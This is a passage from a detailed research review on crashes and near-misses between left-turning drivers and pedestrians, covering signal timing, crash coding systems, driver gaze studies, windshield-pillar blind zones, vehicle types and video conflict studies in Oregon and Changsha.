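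Higher speed makes the same path more likely, because a faster car needs a wider curve. In the turning tests run by Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, the tightest part of a left turn has a radius of 9 m at 10 km/h, 11.75 m at 15 km/h and 14.75 m at 20 or 25 km/h (*Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol*, 2026). These are test-track paths, not measurements of ordinary drivers. In a small intersection, a driver can fit in a wider curve only by starting it earlier or finishing it later, and either way the car may still be turning as it crosses the crosswalk.

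Corner-cutting can also affect which conflicts researchers count. Bonneson and colleagues define the area for left-turn conflicts as the part of the crosswalk that spans the lanes the car should enter, plus 10 feet on either side of the crosswalk. An observer who applied this definition strictly would miss a near-collision in the southern half of the street.

### The last seconds of the green

In the example cycle, Walk ends at second 18 and the green ends at second 30. A same-direction pedestrian who sets off at second 20, against the flashing hand, enters the car's lanes at second 26 and leaves them at second 32. By then the light is yellow, the southbound cars are stopping, and a driver who has waited in the intersection for the whole green can turn. This driver is watching whether the last southbound car will stop and needs to clear the intersection before east–west traffic starts. An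 opposite-direction pedestrian who steps off the curb later, between about seconds 26 and 32, meets the same driver.

The driver is likely to accelerate hard and has little reason to expect anyone to enter the exit lanes. Stopping for the pedestrian is also more awkward than earlier in the cycle, because cross traffic that could hit the turning car from the side is about to get a green light. The pedestrian can avoid the conflict most easily, by not starting to cross late. A pedestrian already halfway across can still pause at the centre line if the car is coming.

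Bonneson and colleagues cite a Calgary study in which some people who started crossing two or three seconds after Walk ended still finished before the flashing hand ended. The researchers considered them less at risk than people who started later. That is reasonable for brisk walkers, but the pedestrian in the example, who starts two seconds late and walks at the design speed, is still in the exit lanes during the yellow.

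Some signals can put even a pedestrian who obeys them in this position. In the example, the flashing hand lasts for the full 12 seconds needed to cross. Some agencies shorten it by the yellow and all-red periods, on the grounds that pedestrians can finish crossing during those. With four seconds of yellow and one of all-red, the hand would flash for only seven seconds and the green would end at second 25. A same-direction pedestrian who left at the end of Walk would then be in the car's lanes from second 24 to second 30, the whole time waiting drivers are clearing the intersection. Bonneson and colleagues suggest fitting the full crossing time into the green where vehicle traffic is light enough.

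Pedestrians can also start too early. Where a protected left turn comes at the beginning of the green, some pedestrians step out when they see the cross traffic stop, in front of drivers who have a green arrow. Hummer and colleagues, as summarised by Bonneson and colleagues, found six times as many conflicts between pedestrians and left-turning vehicles at intersections with the protected turn first as at those with it last.

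### Pedestrians hidden by other vehicles

Drivers turning left from opposite directions face each other across the intersection, so a queue of southbound cars waiting to turn left stands between the example driver and the northwest corner. The queue can hide both an oncoming car in the next lane and an opposite-direction pedestrian stepping off that corner. It does not block the view of the southwest corner, which is further to the left, but the roof pillar of the driver's own car might.

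The Texas guidelines call for a protected turn if drivers cannot see oncoming vehicles 5.5 s away, unless engineers can shift the opposing left-turn lanes sideways to improve the view. Because this test concerns oncoming vehicles, an intersection could pass it even if turning drivers cannot see the far corner.

When two drivers turn through the same gap, the first car can hide a pedestrian by blocking the second driver's view of part of the crosswalk. A pedestrian who has let the first car pass may step out behind it, unaware that another is following. Or the first driver may stop for the pedestrian and the second may go around into the outer exit lane. In both situations the second driver and the pedestrian see each other very late, so the second driver's speed and following distance matter most. A pedestrian can help by stopping at the edge of the first car and looking past it.

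Qi and Guo tested drivers at twelve simulated intersections and recommend permissive turns only where trucks and other large vehicles make up a fairly small share of left-turning traffic. One reason may be that a truck hides much more of the crosswalk than a car does. They also note earlier findings that pedestrians are safer in groups, perhaps because a group is harder to hide and drivers expect people at busy crosswalks. If so, the risk to each pedestrian may be highest at moderately busy crosswalks, where there are enough people for regular conflicts but too few for drivers to expect someone to be crossing.

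### How published classifications sort these conflicts

The US crash-typing manual, FHWA's *PBCAT Pedestrian and Bicycle Crash Analysis Tool Version 3.0 User Guide* (2022), codes each crash by the driver's movement and the pedestrian's direction relative to the driver before either of them turned. When a driver turns left and hits a pedestrian who was heading the same way, the code is L-PS, for "parallel path same direction". If the pedestrian was heading the opposite way, it is L-PO. Euro NCAP makes the same distinction in its tests of automatic braking, in which a car turns left at 10 to 25 km/h while a dummy walks across at 5 km/h in one direction or the other.

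The previous version of the US manual, *Pedestrian and Bicycle Crash Analysis Tool (PBCAT)* (Harkey, Tsai and colleagues, 2006), combined both directions under one number, 781, for pedestrians. Its list of types, *Crash Typing Definitions*, separated the directions only for crashes with cyclists. It also included a type for left-turning drivers who cut the corner, but only for those crashes.

Video studies often sort conflicts by crosswalk instead. *Video-based Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Analysis During Football Games* (Fleischer, Pallack and colleagues, 2024) uses six types, two for each vehicle movement. Type 3 is a conflict between a left-turning vehicle and a pedestrian walking in either direction on the exit crosswalk. Type 4, the other left-turn type, almost certainly occurs on the near crosswalk, because it shares a diagram with the near-crosswalk types for other movements. The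 paper's text places it on the crosswalk to the driver's right, which a left-turning car never crosses.

| Situation | Fleischer and colleagues | Current US manual | Previous US manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-direction pedestrian | Type 3 | L-PS | 781 |
| Opposite-direction pedestrian | Type 3 | L-PO | 781 |
| Late pedestrian or late turn | Type 3 | L-PS or L-PO | 781, possibly 730 ("trapped") |
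| Pedestrian hidden by a vehicle | Type 3 | L-PS or L-PO | 781, possibly 742 ("dart-out") |
| Pedestrian on the near crosswalk | Type 4 | L-CR or L-CL | 782 |
| Pedestrian waiting at the curb | No type | L-ST | 510 |
| Turning car stops and another car hits it | No type | No type | No type, or 140 if the crash then injures a pedestrian |

The older types overlap because some describe movements and others describe causes. If a left-turning driver hits a pedestrian stepping out from behind another car, the crash could be coded as 781 or as 742, "dart-out". The term "dart-out" also draws attention to what the pedestrian did, although the definition includes people who were only walking. The current manual allows one type per crash and records the location separately. According to a shorter guide, FHWA's *PBCAT–Pedestrian and Bicycle Crash Analysis Tool Version 3.0*, this method may also make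 crash data easier to compare with conflicts on video. The comparison will work best if video researchers also record the pedestrian's walking direction.

Bonneson and colleagues instead sort conflicts by who gives way. If a pedestrian steps back, hurries, stops or walks around a car, the conflict is "pedestrian-based", whether or not the driver also reacts. With this broad definition, conflicts are far more common than crashes. They estimate that a crosswalk with oncoming traffic and 100 conflicts a day has one left-turn crash with a pedestrian every seven to ten years, or roughly one per 250,000 to 365,000 conflicts. The estimate is rough because it combines a crash model from Canada with a few hours of video from two intersections in Michigan.

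None of these systems has a code for a left-turning driver who was clearing the intersection on yellow, or for one who had to choose between an oncoming car and a pedestrian. FHWA cautions that crash reports are not designed to record signal phases or traffic conditions, so more detailed codes would not be enough. Researchers need video that shows the signal, or recordings from the vehicle, to tell these cases apart.

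## Where do drivers look, and what can they not see?

A driver who hits someone on the exit crosswalk may not have looked there, or may have looked while part of the car hid the person. Researchers study the first possibility with eye-tracking and the second by measuring blind zones. Both seem to matter, but the main studies each measure only one, so they don't show what share of these crashes each problem causes.

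### The Oregon simulator study

Suburban Washington County, Oregon, replaced many protected left turns with flashing yellow arrows, then stopped using the arrows at several intersections after reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Marnell and colleagues modelled intersections from the county in a full-cab driving simulator and tracked drivers' eyes as they turned left. They had usable data from 27 of 38 participants, after eight dropped out with simulator sickness and three produced unusable data.

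Each driver was to make 24 turns from a five-lane road with a 45 mph limit. The turns covered every combination of four pedestrian settings, two signal displays and three levels of oncoming traffic. The levels were zero, three and nine vehicles, according to *Driver Behavior in the Presence of Pedestrians at Signalized Intersections* (Hurwitz and Monsere, 2013). A driver counted as having looked at something if their gaze rested on it for more than a tenth of a second.

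| Pedestrians on the exit crosswalk | Cases | Driver never looked at them | Average time looking at pedestrians | Average time looking at oncoming vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, walking towards the driver (opposite-direction) | 152 | 10 (7%) | 1.5 s | 5.4 s |
| One, walking away (same-direction) | 150 | 6 (4%) | 1.6 s | 5.1 s |
| Four, two each way | 309 | 16 (5%) | 3.0 s | 4.7 s |
| None | 158 | 62 (39%) never looked where pedestrians might be | – | – |

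Chance could easily explain the differences between the first three rows in how often drivers failed to look. The percentages are also shares of turns, although the paper uses the words "drivers" and "subjects". Each driver met each setting up to six times, so two inattentive drivers could account for all ten failures to look in the first row. Even if every turn were independent, ten failures in 152 turns would be consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 12%.

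The rows add up to 769 cases, but 27 drivers could make only 648 turns. Marnell and colleagues probably scored the two pairs of pedestrians in the third row separately. Halving that row gives about 615 turns, close to the 620 that TREC reports for the project. (The paper also mentions 530 usable observations, which fits neither number.)

### Where the other percentages come from

The figure to use for the share of drivers who never looked at the pedestrians is 4% to 7%. TREC's summary of the original project report gives this range, and so does *Flashing-yellow-arrow research spotlights pedestrian safety risk* from OTREC, the research consortium that paid for the work. OTREC correctly describes it as a share of cases with pedestrians present.

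The "5 to 11 percent" in Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2013) probably comes from a faulty column in the conference paper. That column lists 92%, 95% and 89% next to the counts of drivers who did look, which would leave 5% to 11% who did not. The percentages calculated from the counts are 93%, 96% and 95%.

Oregon State University's press release, *Pedestrians at serious risk when drivers are 'permitted' to turn left* (2013), gives a range of 4% to 9%, but the 9% has no obvious source in the paper's table. School Transportation News' *University Research* then presented the range as a comparison, reporting that drivers were 4% to 9% more likely to miss pedestrians on permitted turns than on protected ones. The experiment had no protected turns, so it can't support that claim.

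### What changed where drivers looked

Drivers spent about twice as long looking at four pedestrians as at one. That is less time per person, but seeing any of the four gives a driver a reason to wait. Drivers spent less time looking at pedestrians when there were more oncoming vehicles. This may be partly because a pedestrian can finish crossing while the driver is still waiting for, say, nine cars to pass, which leaves no pedestrian to look at.

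*Three- or Four-Section Displays for Permissive Left Turns?* (Hurwitz, Monsere and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers looked at the same things for about as long whether the flashing arrow had its own section of the signal or shared one with the green arrow. Both displays used the flashing arrow, so the result does not show whether drivers look at pedestrians more or less with a flashing arrow than with a circular green.

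Drivers nearly always looked at a pedestrian who was there, but in 39% of turns (last row) they never checked an empty crosswalk. Many drivers seem not to search for pedestrians, and often look because a pedestrian catches their eye. This works when the pedestrian is in plain view, but a person behind a pillar, or still on the sidewalk when the driver glances over, will not catch the driver's eye.

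Marnell and colleagues similarly conclude that the problem is drivers who don't search rather than drivers who look without seeing. Their data can't really separate the two, because a driver who stared at a pedestrian without registering them would count as having looked, and one who noticed the pedestrian in peripheral vision would count as having missed them.

A missed look rarely leads to a crash. The simulator drivers failed to look about one time in twenty, but Bonneson and colleagues, cited in the previous section, estimated one crash per several hundred thousand conflicts. In almost all turns where the driver fails to look, peripheral vision, luck or the pedestrian must prevent the collision.

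It is also unclear how closely behavior in the simulator matches behavior on the street. Hurwitz and Monsere compared the simulator results with 48 hours of video from an intersection in Beaverton, Oregon. Stopping positions were similar: 67% were before the crosswalk on the street and 72% in the simulator. But 68% of drivers on the street came to a full stop, compared with 48% in the simulator. They could not check eye movements against the video, and the simulator participants' average age was under 26.

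A second simulator study, *Pedestrian safety under permissive left-turn signal control* (Qi and Guoguo, 2017), follows up Qi and Guo's earlier report. It found that the share of trucks among left-turning vehicles and the number of pedestrians both significantly affected pedestrian safety. Neither effect can be clearly attributed to attention or to visibility. A truck ahead hides part of the crosswalk, but it also changes how the driver behind follows and waits. Drivers look more often when there are more pedestrians, but more people are also at risk of being hit.

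### Drivers' eyes in ordinary traffic

Naturalistic studies use cameras in people's own cars to record months of normal driving. Angell, Aich and colleagues (2015), in *An Exploration of Driver Behavior During Turns at Intersections*, searched two such collections at Virginia Tech for drivers of different ages making the same turn at the same place. The collections held more than 130,000 trips, but the main comparison of left turns used only 36 drivers, with four teenagers, four middle-aged parents and four drivers over 70 for each of three turns. Two of the turns were at a T-junction without signals in Blacksburg, Virginia, one across oncoming traffic and one with no oncoming traffic. The third was a protected turn elsewhere.

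Before turning, drivers looked ahead for longest where they had to judge a gap in oncoming traffic. In the part of the turn where another vehicle could hit them, over 90% of their glances were forward. This is somewhat reassuring, because the turn brings the exit crosswalk in front of the car. But the researchers coded glances by broad direction, such as "forward" or "left window", so a forward glance could have been at a pedestrian, a car or the lane.

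Older and younger drivers differed more in head movement than in glances. In the turn without oncoming traffic, older drivers moved their heads through only about 30 degrees before setting off, and kept them towards the traffic coming from the right. They could turn their heads through 136 degrees on average, so stiff necks don't explain the small movement. Angell and colleagues interpret it as a strategy of watching the greatest threat, and warn that drivers who do this could fail to check other areas, including those where pedestrians are. In a left turn, the exit crosswalk is initially on the driver's left, the side these drivers neglected. Angell and colleagues also summarise an earlier on-road experiment by Bao and Boyle, which found that drivers in general looked more towards the side opposite their turn.

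Older drivers also turned more slowly, and teenagers turned fastest. Older drivers seemed to wait for longer gaps, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Even the clear results are tentative because there were only four drivers per group and turn.

None of this is direct evidence about pedestrians. Angell and colleagues counted vehicles in each video but did not record whether pedestrians were present. Wang and colleagues' left-turn data also concern gaps between cars. One Florida project, *Understanding Interactions between Drivers and Pedestrian Features at Signalized Intersections*, did use a large national set of naturalistic recordings to study pedestrian safety, but it did so by examining drivers' responses to signs such as "Turning Vehicles Yield to Pedestrians".

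### The blind zone behind the pillar

The pillars on either side of the windshield, called A-pillars, hold up the roof and hide a wedge of the scene from the driver. The wedge widens with distance:

hidden width = 2 × distance × tan(hidden angle / 2)

A pillar that blocks 6 degrees of the driver's view hides a width of 2 × 12 × tan 3° ≈ 1.3 m at a distance of 12 m, which is more than enough to hide an adult. While the driver waits, a pedestrian walking at 1.2 m/s takes about a second to cross the hidden area. Someone standing in that area on the corner can stay hidden as long as the car is stationary.

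With two eyes, a driver can see much of what a thin pillar hides from each eye alone. A pillar 8 cm wide and 75 cm away hides 6 degrees from each eye, but the two hidden strips only partly overlap. With eyes 6.5 cm apart, the strip hidden from both is just 0.3 m wide at 12 m. To hide a 1.3 m strip from both eyes at that distance, the pillar would have to be about 14 cm wide or have a mirror beside it that adds to the obstruction. Leaning 10 cm to one side brings a person in the middle of the strip back into view, but only a driver who is searching for pedestrians has a reason to lean.

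The pillar turns with the car, so whether the driver can see a pedestrian depends on the pedestrian's bearing relative to the car. In a simple model, the car is a single point at the driver's eyes and follows a quarter circle with a radius of 10 m at 5 m/s (18 km/h). A same-direction pedestrian walks along a line 3 m beyond the end of the curve and will meet the car there. This pedestrian is 67 degrees to the left of straight ahead when the turn begins, 52 degrees after one second, 36 after two and 17 after three. The bearing shifts by about 16 degrees a second, so a 6-degree pillar hides any one point on the pedestrian's body for only about 0.4 s.

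At half that speed, the bearing changes about half as fast, and on the final straight stretch it stops changing altogether. From there to the meeting point, it stays at the angle given by

tan(bearing) = walking speed / car speed = 1.2/2.5, or about 26 degrees

If the pillar is at that angle, the pedestrian stays behind it until the car and pedestrian meet. At 3 m, the strip it hides is 0.3 m wide, so part of an adult would show on either side. With the crosswalk 6 m beyond the curve, the constant bearing begins almost 7 m from the pedestrian, where the strip is 0.7 m wide and can hide an adult completely. A slow turn gives the driver more time to stop but can also keep the pedestrian hidden for longer.

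*Vehicle blind zones and pedestrian safety at intersections* (Jagtap and Jermakian, 2025) simulated 20 real vehicles and found the same pattern, with pedestrians staying in the blind zone longest when the car was slow and the walker was fast. In left turns, pedestrians coming from the driver's side were hidden for 1.7 s on average, and those from the passenger's side for 0.8 s. At the rate in the 18 km/h example, hiding a pedestrian for 1.7 s would take an obstruction about 27 degrees wide. That is far wider than a bare pillar, but the simulated blind zones also included side mirrors. The total area of a vehicle's blind zone did not predict how long it hid a pedestrian. The obstruction's position and the car's movement also matter.

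Matsui and Oikawa (2024), in *Effect of A-Pillar Blind Spots on a Driver's Pedestrian Visibility*, tested real vehicles in Japan, where a right turn mirrors an American left turn. They told a professional driver to keep watching a pedestrian dummy from the moment it came into sight, which minimized inattention. The sedan's pillar still hid a dummy on the far side for 46% of the distance in a right turn. The truck's pillar hid it for 18%, so a bigger vehicle does not always have a worse view past the pillar. The test used only one driver and two vehicles, but it shows that a pillar can hide a pedestrian even from a driver who is paying full attention.

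### Crashes by type of vehicle

If blind zones cause crashes, vehicles with poorer views should hit more pedestrians while turning. *The association between pedestrian crash types and passenger vehicle types* (Hu and Cicchino, 2022), an IIHS study, compared cars with larger vehicles. It used odds ratios, which here compare vehicle types by their number of left-turn crashes per crash in which the vehicle was going straight and hit someone crossing. If cars had 10 left-turn crashes per 100 straight ones and pickups had 20, the odds ratio for pickups would be 2.

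Among crashes at US intersections that killed a pedestrian, IIHS found that the odds of the vehicle turning left rather than going straight were about twice as high for SUVs as for cars, nearly three times as high for vans and minivans, and nearly four times as high for pickups. SSTI's *Drivers of pickups and SUVs more likely to strike pedestrians while turning* (2022) gives the exact increases for SUVs (94%) and pickups (270%), but wrongly describes them as increases in the chance of hitting a pedestrian. The figures only compare types of fatal crash, and the ratio for pickups could be high because they killed few pedestrians while going straight.

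The differences between vehicle types are much smaller for crashes of all severities. In North Carolina, the odds of a left-turn crash were 42% higher for pickups than for cars and 23% higher for SUVs. Vehicle shape is a likely reason for the gap. Many people survive being hit by a turning car, but a pickup's tall front may kill them at the same speed. Turning deaths would then be more common among pickups even if their drivers saw as well as car drivers do.

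Right turns fit this reading. In the fatal crashes, the odds of a right turn were 89% higher for pickups and 63% higher for SUVs than for cars, but in North Carolina the vehicle types did not differ significantly. The North Carolina left-turn figures are therefore the better guide to whether drivers of larger vehicles hit more people. IIHS suggested pillars as the explanation at the time but had not measured any.

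### Crashes by how much the driver can see

In *Effects of driver direct visibility in passenger vehicles*, Hu and Cicchino (2026) used cameras placed at a driver's eye position to map the areas hidden from the driver in 168 vehicle designs. They matched the maps to police-reported crashes in Connecticut, Florida, Maryland, Michigan, New Jersey, Ohio and Pennsylvania. Their 2025 preprint, which describes the method, covers 1,539 crashes with left-turning vehicles and 2,954 with vehicles going straight, all between 2017 and 2021. It adjusts for speed limit, weather, light, and the driver's and pedestrian's age and sex.

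The study measured the driver-side blind zone as the share of ground the driver cannot see within a quarter circle reaching 18 m from the vehicle's left front corner. The left-turn odds ratios below come from the published paper, and the right-turn ones come from the preprint.

| What the driver can see | Comparison | Left turns | Right turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver-side blind zone | 20–30% against 20% or less | 1.62 | not tested |
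| Driver-side blind zone | Over 30% against 20% or less | 1.75 | not tested |
| Passenger-side blind zone | Over 65% against 50% or less | not tested | 0.92, not significant |
| Width of view between the pillars | 85° or less against over 90° | 1.50 | 1.09, not significant |
| Nearest visible ground ahead | Over 9 m against 6 m or less | 1.35 | 0.96, not significant |

The contrast with right turns is the strongest evidence for the visibility explanation. If careless drivers simply preferred vehicles with poor views, those vehicles should also do worse in right turns. The right-turn estimates are close to 1, although with only 575 right-turn crashes the study could have missed a modest effect. Jagtap and Jermakian also found that vehicles rarely hid pedestrians during right turns.

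In the blind-zone result, nearly all of the increase comes between small and medium blind zones, and going from medium to large adds only about 8%. Fewer than a quarter of the vehicle designs had a small blind zone, so the ratios depend on how this minority compares with the rest.

The driver-side blind zone doesn't explain the excess among larger vehicles either. For a man of average height, it covered 29% of the quarter circle in cars, 26% in SUVs and 24.5% in pickups, even though cars did better on the other two measures. Using the average views for each type, the preprint estimates left-turn odds 47% higher for a pickup than for a car and 18% higher for an SUV, close to North Carolina's 42% and 23%. The agreement is partly luck, because the whole SUV estimate comes from the 90-degree cut-off falling between the average view between the pillars in cars (90.6 degrees) and in SUVs (86.8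 degrees). If the average view in cars had been one degree narrower, the estimated increase for SUVs would have been zero.

Blind zones differ for shorter drivers. For a woman 150 cm tall, pickups had the largest driver-side blind zones, at 37%, and cars had among the smallest, at 31%. The crash analysis used the average man's view for all drivers, which probably makes its results less precise.

Like the earlier study, this one relies on crashes in which the vehicle was going straight for comparison. The odds that a crash involved a left turn rather than straight travel were more than twice as high for female pedestrians as for male pedestrians. Pillars block a driver's view of men and women alike, so the difference presumably reflects where and when people walk. Vehicles may also differ in where and when they are driven in ways that the adjustments miss, for example if owners of one model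 do more of their driving in town.

Almost 90% of the vehicles were older than model year 2019, and the analysis left out those with automatic braking for pedestrians. Visibility may be worse in newer designs. IIHS reports that between 1997 and 2023, the area drivers could see within 10 m ahead shrank by up to 58% in three popular SUVs and by less than 8% in two cars.

### Attention or visibility?

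The attention explanation has more direct evidence because researchers watched drivers fail to look, but they did so in a simulator, and the evidence does not include crashes. The visibility explanation is based on thousands of real crashes, but no one knows where those drivers were looking. Hu and Cicchino suggest that attention is one reason for the right-turn result, because drivers turning right watch for cars from the left and many never look at the pedestrian, so a clear view makes no difference.

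In left turns, the two causes probably combine. A driver who glances at the crosswalk once may do so while the pedestrian is hidden behind the pillar, see nobody, and go back to watching traffic. This could have happened in the simulator too, because a complete Ford Fusion cab presumably has its pillars, so some of the drivers who "never looked" at a pedestrian may have been unable to see one.

The Hamilton study found a higher risk in left turns without oncoming traffic, which is some evidence that divided attention is not the full explanation. However, the timing of those turns could explain the higher risk equally well.

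Crash records could provide a clearer test if police reports gave the pedestrian's direction. The left pillar mainly hides same-direction pedestrians, who come from that side, so if pillars cause the excess crashes in vehicles with poor views, the excess should be largest among those pedestrians. If inattention alone were the cause, direction should matter about equally in every vehicle. The seven-state analysis did not separate crashes by pedestrian direction.

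A simulator experiment could repeat the same turns with and without windshield pillars. If drivers missed as many pedestrians without the pillars, inattention would be a better explanation than a blocked view.

The most convincing evidence would come from recordings of near-collisions in ordinary traffic that track the driver's eyes and head and the pedestrian's position, combined with measurements of the vehicle's blind zone. Researchers could then tell at each moment whether the driver could have seen the pedestrian and whether the driver looked. Roadside cameras show who yields but not where drivers look. Automated vehicles with roof-mounted sensors offer a rougher comparison because windshield pillars don't block their view, though other vehicles still can.

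## What do cameras at intersections show about drivers and pedestrians?

Cameras record many close encounters for every crash. In video from the Portland area of Oregon, pedestrians usually reached the shared part of the crosswalk before the turning car did, and few drivers braked hard. In Changsha, China, left-turning drivers made the pedestrian give way in about three-quarters of conflicts. Researchers also use close encounters to predict the number of crashes, but the predictions are still too uncertain to replace crash records.

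### From video to a list of encounters

Fleischer and colleagues, who filmed an intersection near the University of Florida's football stadium, describe the usual steps for tracking road users on video. A fisheye camera takes ten frames a second. In each frame, software draws a box around every vehicle and pedestrian it recognises and uses the centre of the box as that road user's position. A second program links the boxes across frames to trace each road user's path. The software then corrects the lens distortion so that distances in the image correspond to distances on the ground.

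The software finds post-encroachment times (PETs) by dividing the intersection into a grid and logging when each road user enters and leaves each cell. Fleischer and colleagues record every PET below 10 seconds and treat those of around 3 seconds or less as severe.

Time to collision (TTC) is harder to calculate during a turn. The Florida software projects each road user's path straight ahead and checks whether both would reach the point where the paths cross at the same time. A car halfway through a left turn points about 45 degrees away from its final direction, so the projected line can miss a pedestrian in the car's actual path. Post-encroachment time (PET) avoids this problem because it uses the paths road users actually took.

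Both measures can miss a pedestrian who gives way. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *A Real-time Evaluation Framework for Pedestrian's Potential Risk at Non-Signalized Intersections*, point out that a pedestrian who slows down for an approaching car produces a high value, which looks safe. If a driver forces someone on the exit crosswalk to stop and wait for six seconds, a study that counts only PETs up to 5 seconds would not record the encounter.

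### How the threshold changes the count

Researchers have to decide how close an encounter must be to count as a conflict. The table shows eleven invented encounters between left-turning cars and pedestrians at two intersections.

| Intersection | PETs (seconds) | 1.5 s or less | 3 s or less | 5 s or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2, 1.4, 2.8, 4.6 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 1.9, 2.2, 2.7, 3.4, 3.9, 4.1, 4.8 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
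| Both | | 2 | 6 | 11 |

With no change in anyone's behavior, intersection A looks worse than B at the lowest threshold, the two look equal at 3 seconds, and B looks worse at 5 seconds.

Researchers have used all three thresholds. Orfanou, Vlahogianni and Yannis found cut-offs from 1 second to more than 5 seconds in the earlier work they reviewed for *Assessing Traffic Safety of Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction at Intersections, Mid-Block Crossings and Jaywalking*. Lord used 3 seconds in his 1996 study of left turns, while others called only PETs of 1.5 seconds or less "dangerous". In one scheme in the review, the minimum safe PET is shorter when the vehicle passes first than when the pedestrian does. Orfanou and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency makes studies hard to compare.

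The number of close encounters counted depends heavily on the limit set for post-encroachment time (PET). Hurwitz, Jashami and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent set of hand-checked encounters in *Developing Guidance on Leading Pedestrian Intervals and Curb Extensions*. They filmed eleven intersections in Portland and Lake Oswego, Oregon, mostly for two 12-hour days each, and filmed three of them again after a signal change. Students watched the video, counted 67,668 turning vehicles and 13,969 pedestrians, and timed the close encounters to the nearest quarter of a second. They found 2,916 PETs of 5 seconds or less, but only 768 were within 3 seconds and 53 within 1.5 seconds.

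Many of the 2,916 encounters were probably legal and uneventful. Oregon drivers must wait until a pedestrian has cleared the lane they are turning into and walked another 6 feet. A pedestrian walking 3.5 feet per second covers that distance in about 1.7 seconds. A driver who waits only as long as the law requires and then crosses behind the pedestrian therefore has a PET of about 1.7 seconds, which Hurwitz and colleagues class as a conflict of medium severity.

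### Who goes first in Oregon

About 35% of the turning vehicles in the Oregon study turned left and the rest turned right, so the results combine both movements. The pedestrian reached the conflict point first in more than 80% of conflicts at every intersection except Holgate Boulevard and 92nd Avenue, where the figure was 65%.

A pedestrian can arrive first because the driver yielded or because oncoming traffic was still holding the driver up. Even so, the pattern fits drivers who usually see the pedestrian and time their turn to pass behind.

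Drivers also seem to make most adjustments early. At most of the intersections, the students saw no hard braking or swerving in at least 95% of conflicts. Pedestrians rarely reacted sharply either, although at one intersection about 7% ran or stopped hard. These figures don't include gentle braking or slight steering, so they can't show exactly how drivers made room.

Half of the drivers in conflicts turned at less than about 7 mph (11 km/h), and 85% at less than about 10 mph (16 km/h). These speeds are much lower than the 27 km/h in the earlier worked example, where the driver accelerates without slowing for anyone. The Oregon speeds are also averages over the two crosswalks a turning car crosses, and the car may be moving faster at the second. Only 12 of the 2,916 conflicts combined a PET of 1.5 seconds or less with a speed above 9 mph.

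The share of drivers who stopped varied widely between intersections. At Holgate and 92nd, 69% of drivers in conflicts rolled through without stopping. At 10th Avenue and Burnside Street in downtown Portland, about 70% started from a stop in the second round of filming. Rolling leaves a driver less time to react, as the worked example showed, but a driver who slows early may pass safely behind a pedestrian without stopping.

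Conflicts happened an average of 15 seconds after the Walk signal came on. By then, a pedestrian who started promptly and walked at the design speed would have finished crossing a 42-foot-wide street. Many of the pedestrians in conflicts must therefore have been crossing a wider street, walking slowly or starting late. A leading pedestrian interval would not directly help these pedestrians.

At some crosswalks, pedestrians walking one way were more likely to be in conflicts than those walking the other way. On the west leg of Holgate and 104th, people walking north made up 57% of pedestrians but 76% of those in conflicts. They were walking in the same direction that a northbound driver travels before turning left. But this crosswalk had only 37 conflicts, and about 70% of the vehicles turning across it were turning right, so it is weak evidence about left turns.

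### Busy and quiet crosswalks

The Oregon data also show why conflict counts should be adjusted for exposure, such as the number of people crossing. In the first round of filming, the intersection of 10th and Burnside, next to a large bookshop, had five times as many conflicts as Holgate and 92nd.

| Intersection | Turning vehicles | Pedestrians | Conflicts | Conflicts per 100 vehicles | Conflicts per 100 pedestrians |
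|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th and Burnside | 2,058 | 4,940 | 792 | 38 | 16 |
| Holgate and 92nd | 10,855 | 330 | 159 | 1.5 | 48 |

A driver turning at Burnside was about 26 times as likely to be in a conflict as one turning at Holgate, but a pedestrian at Holgate was three times as likely to be in one as a pedestrian at Burnside. The total matters most to a city that wants to prevent the most injuries, while the last column is more useful to a person deciding where to cross. That column doesn't show how dangerous each conflict was.

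It is less clear whether drivers yield more readily to groups. Burnside had the largest groups, averaging 1.5 people, and the slowest turning speeds. But 1.8% of its conflicts had a PET of 1.5 seconds or less, the same share as for all the intersections combined. Drivers there may have turned slowly out of courtesy towards groups, or because they had to wait for one pedestrian after another on a downtown street. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare how the same drivers, or at least drivers at the same crosswalk, treat groups and people walking alone.

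### The Changsha comparison

In *Left-turning vehicle-pedestrian conflicts at signalized intersections with traffic lights*, He, Li and colleagues (2019) studied only left turns in Changsha and recorded who gave way. They first visited a random sample of 216 intersections. At 57 of them (26%), left-turning drivers had a green light while pedestrians had a Walk signal on the crosswalk the drivers would cross. This was more common at four-way intersections (35%) than at T-junctions (12%).

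They then chose three pairs of intersections. The two intersections in each pair were the same type and had similar numbers of pedestrians, but only one had these conflicting signals. The team filmed them for a total of 54 hours in the summer of 2015. They counted a conflict only when the driver or the pedestrian slowed or stopped for the other. A conflict was "safe" if the driver slowed or stopped, and "risky" if the driver did not yield and the pedestrian had to stop or change course.

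| | Conflicting signals | Separate signals |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in safe conflicts | 10.2% | 3.2% |
| Vehicles in risky conflicts | 35.7% | 8.0% |
| Pedestrians in safe conflicts | 6.2% | 1.9% |
| Pedestrians in risky conflicts | 21.8% | 4.8% |

After adjusting for traffic, time of day and day of the week, He and colleagues estimated that with conflicting signals, risky conflicts were 3.1 times as common per vehicle (95% interval 1.6 to 6.2). Per pedestrian, they were 4.0 times as common (2.7 to 6.1).

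Drivers yielded in 22% of conflicts (10.2 out of every 45.9) with conflicting signals and in 29% with separate signals. Separate signals therefore seem to have worked mainly by preventing encounters, since drivers who encountered a pedestrian were only slightly more likely to yield.

Risky conflicts per vehicle were 18% less common at peak hours and 15% less common on weekdays, but became more common as the number of vehicles rose. The team did not measure speeds, so it is hard to tell whether slower traffic explains the peak-hour result.

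The paper describes the study as a natural experiment, but nobody altered the signals during it. The study compared six intersections at one time, and the three with conflicting signals may have differed in other ways, such as width or turning speed. Matching on pedestrian numbers addresses only part of this problem. The difference is large enough that the signals are still the most likely explanation, especially because separate signals remove most lawful encounters by design.

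The finding that conflicting signals brought no gain in efficiency is weaker. Slightly fewer vehicles per second and per metre of road passed through the intersections with conflicting signals, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only three pairs of intersections, the study could easily have missed a real effect. The paper also describes the measure in two ways, one of which divides the count by the length of the green light. That calculation leaves out the main drawback of a separate turn phase, which is that it takes green time from everyone else.

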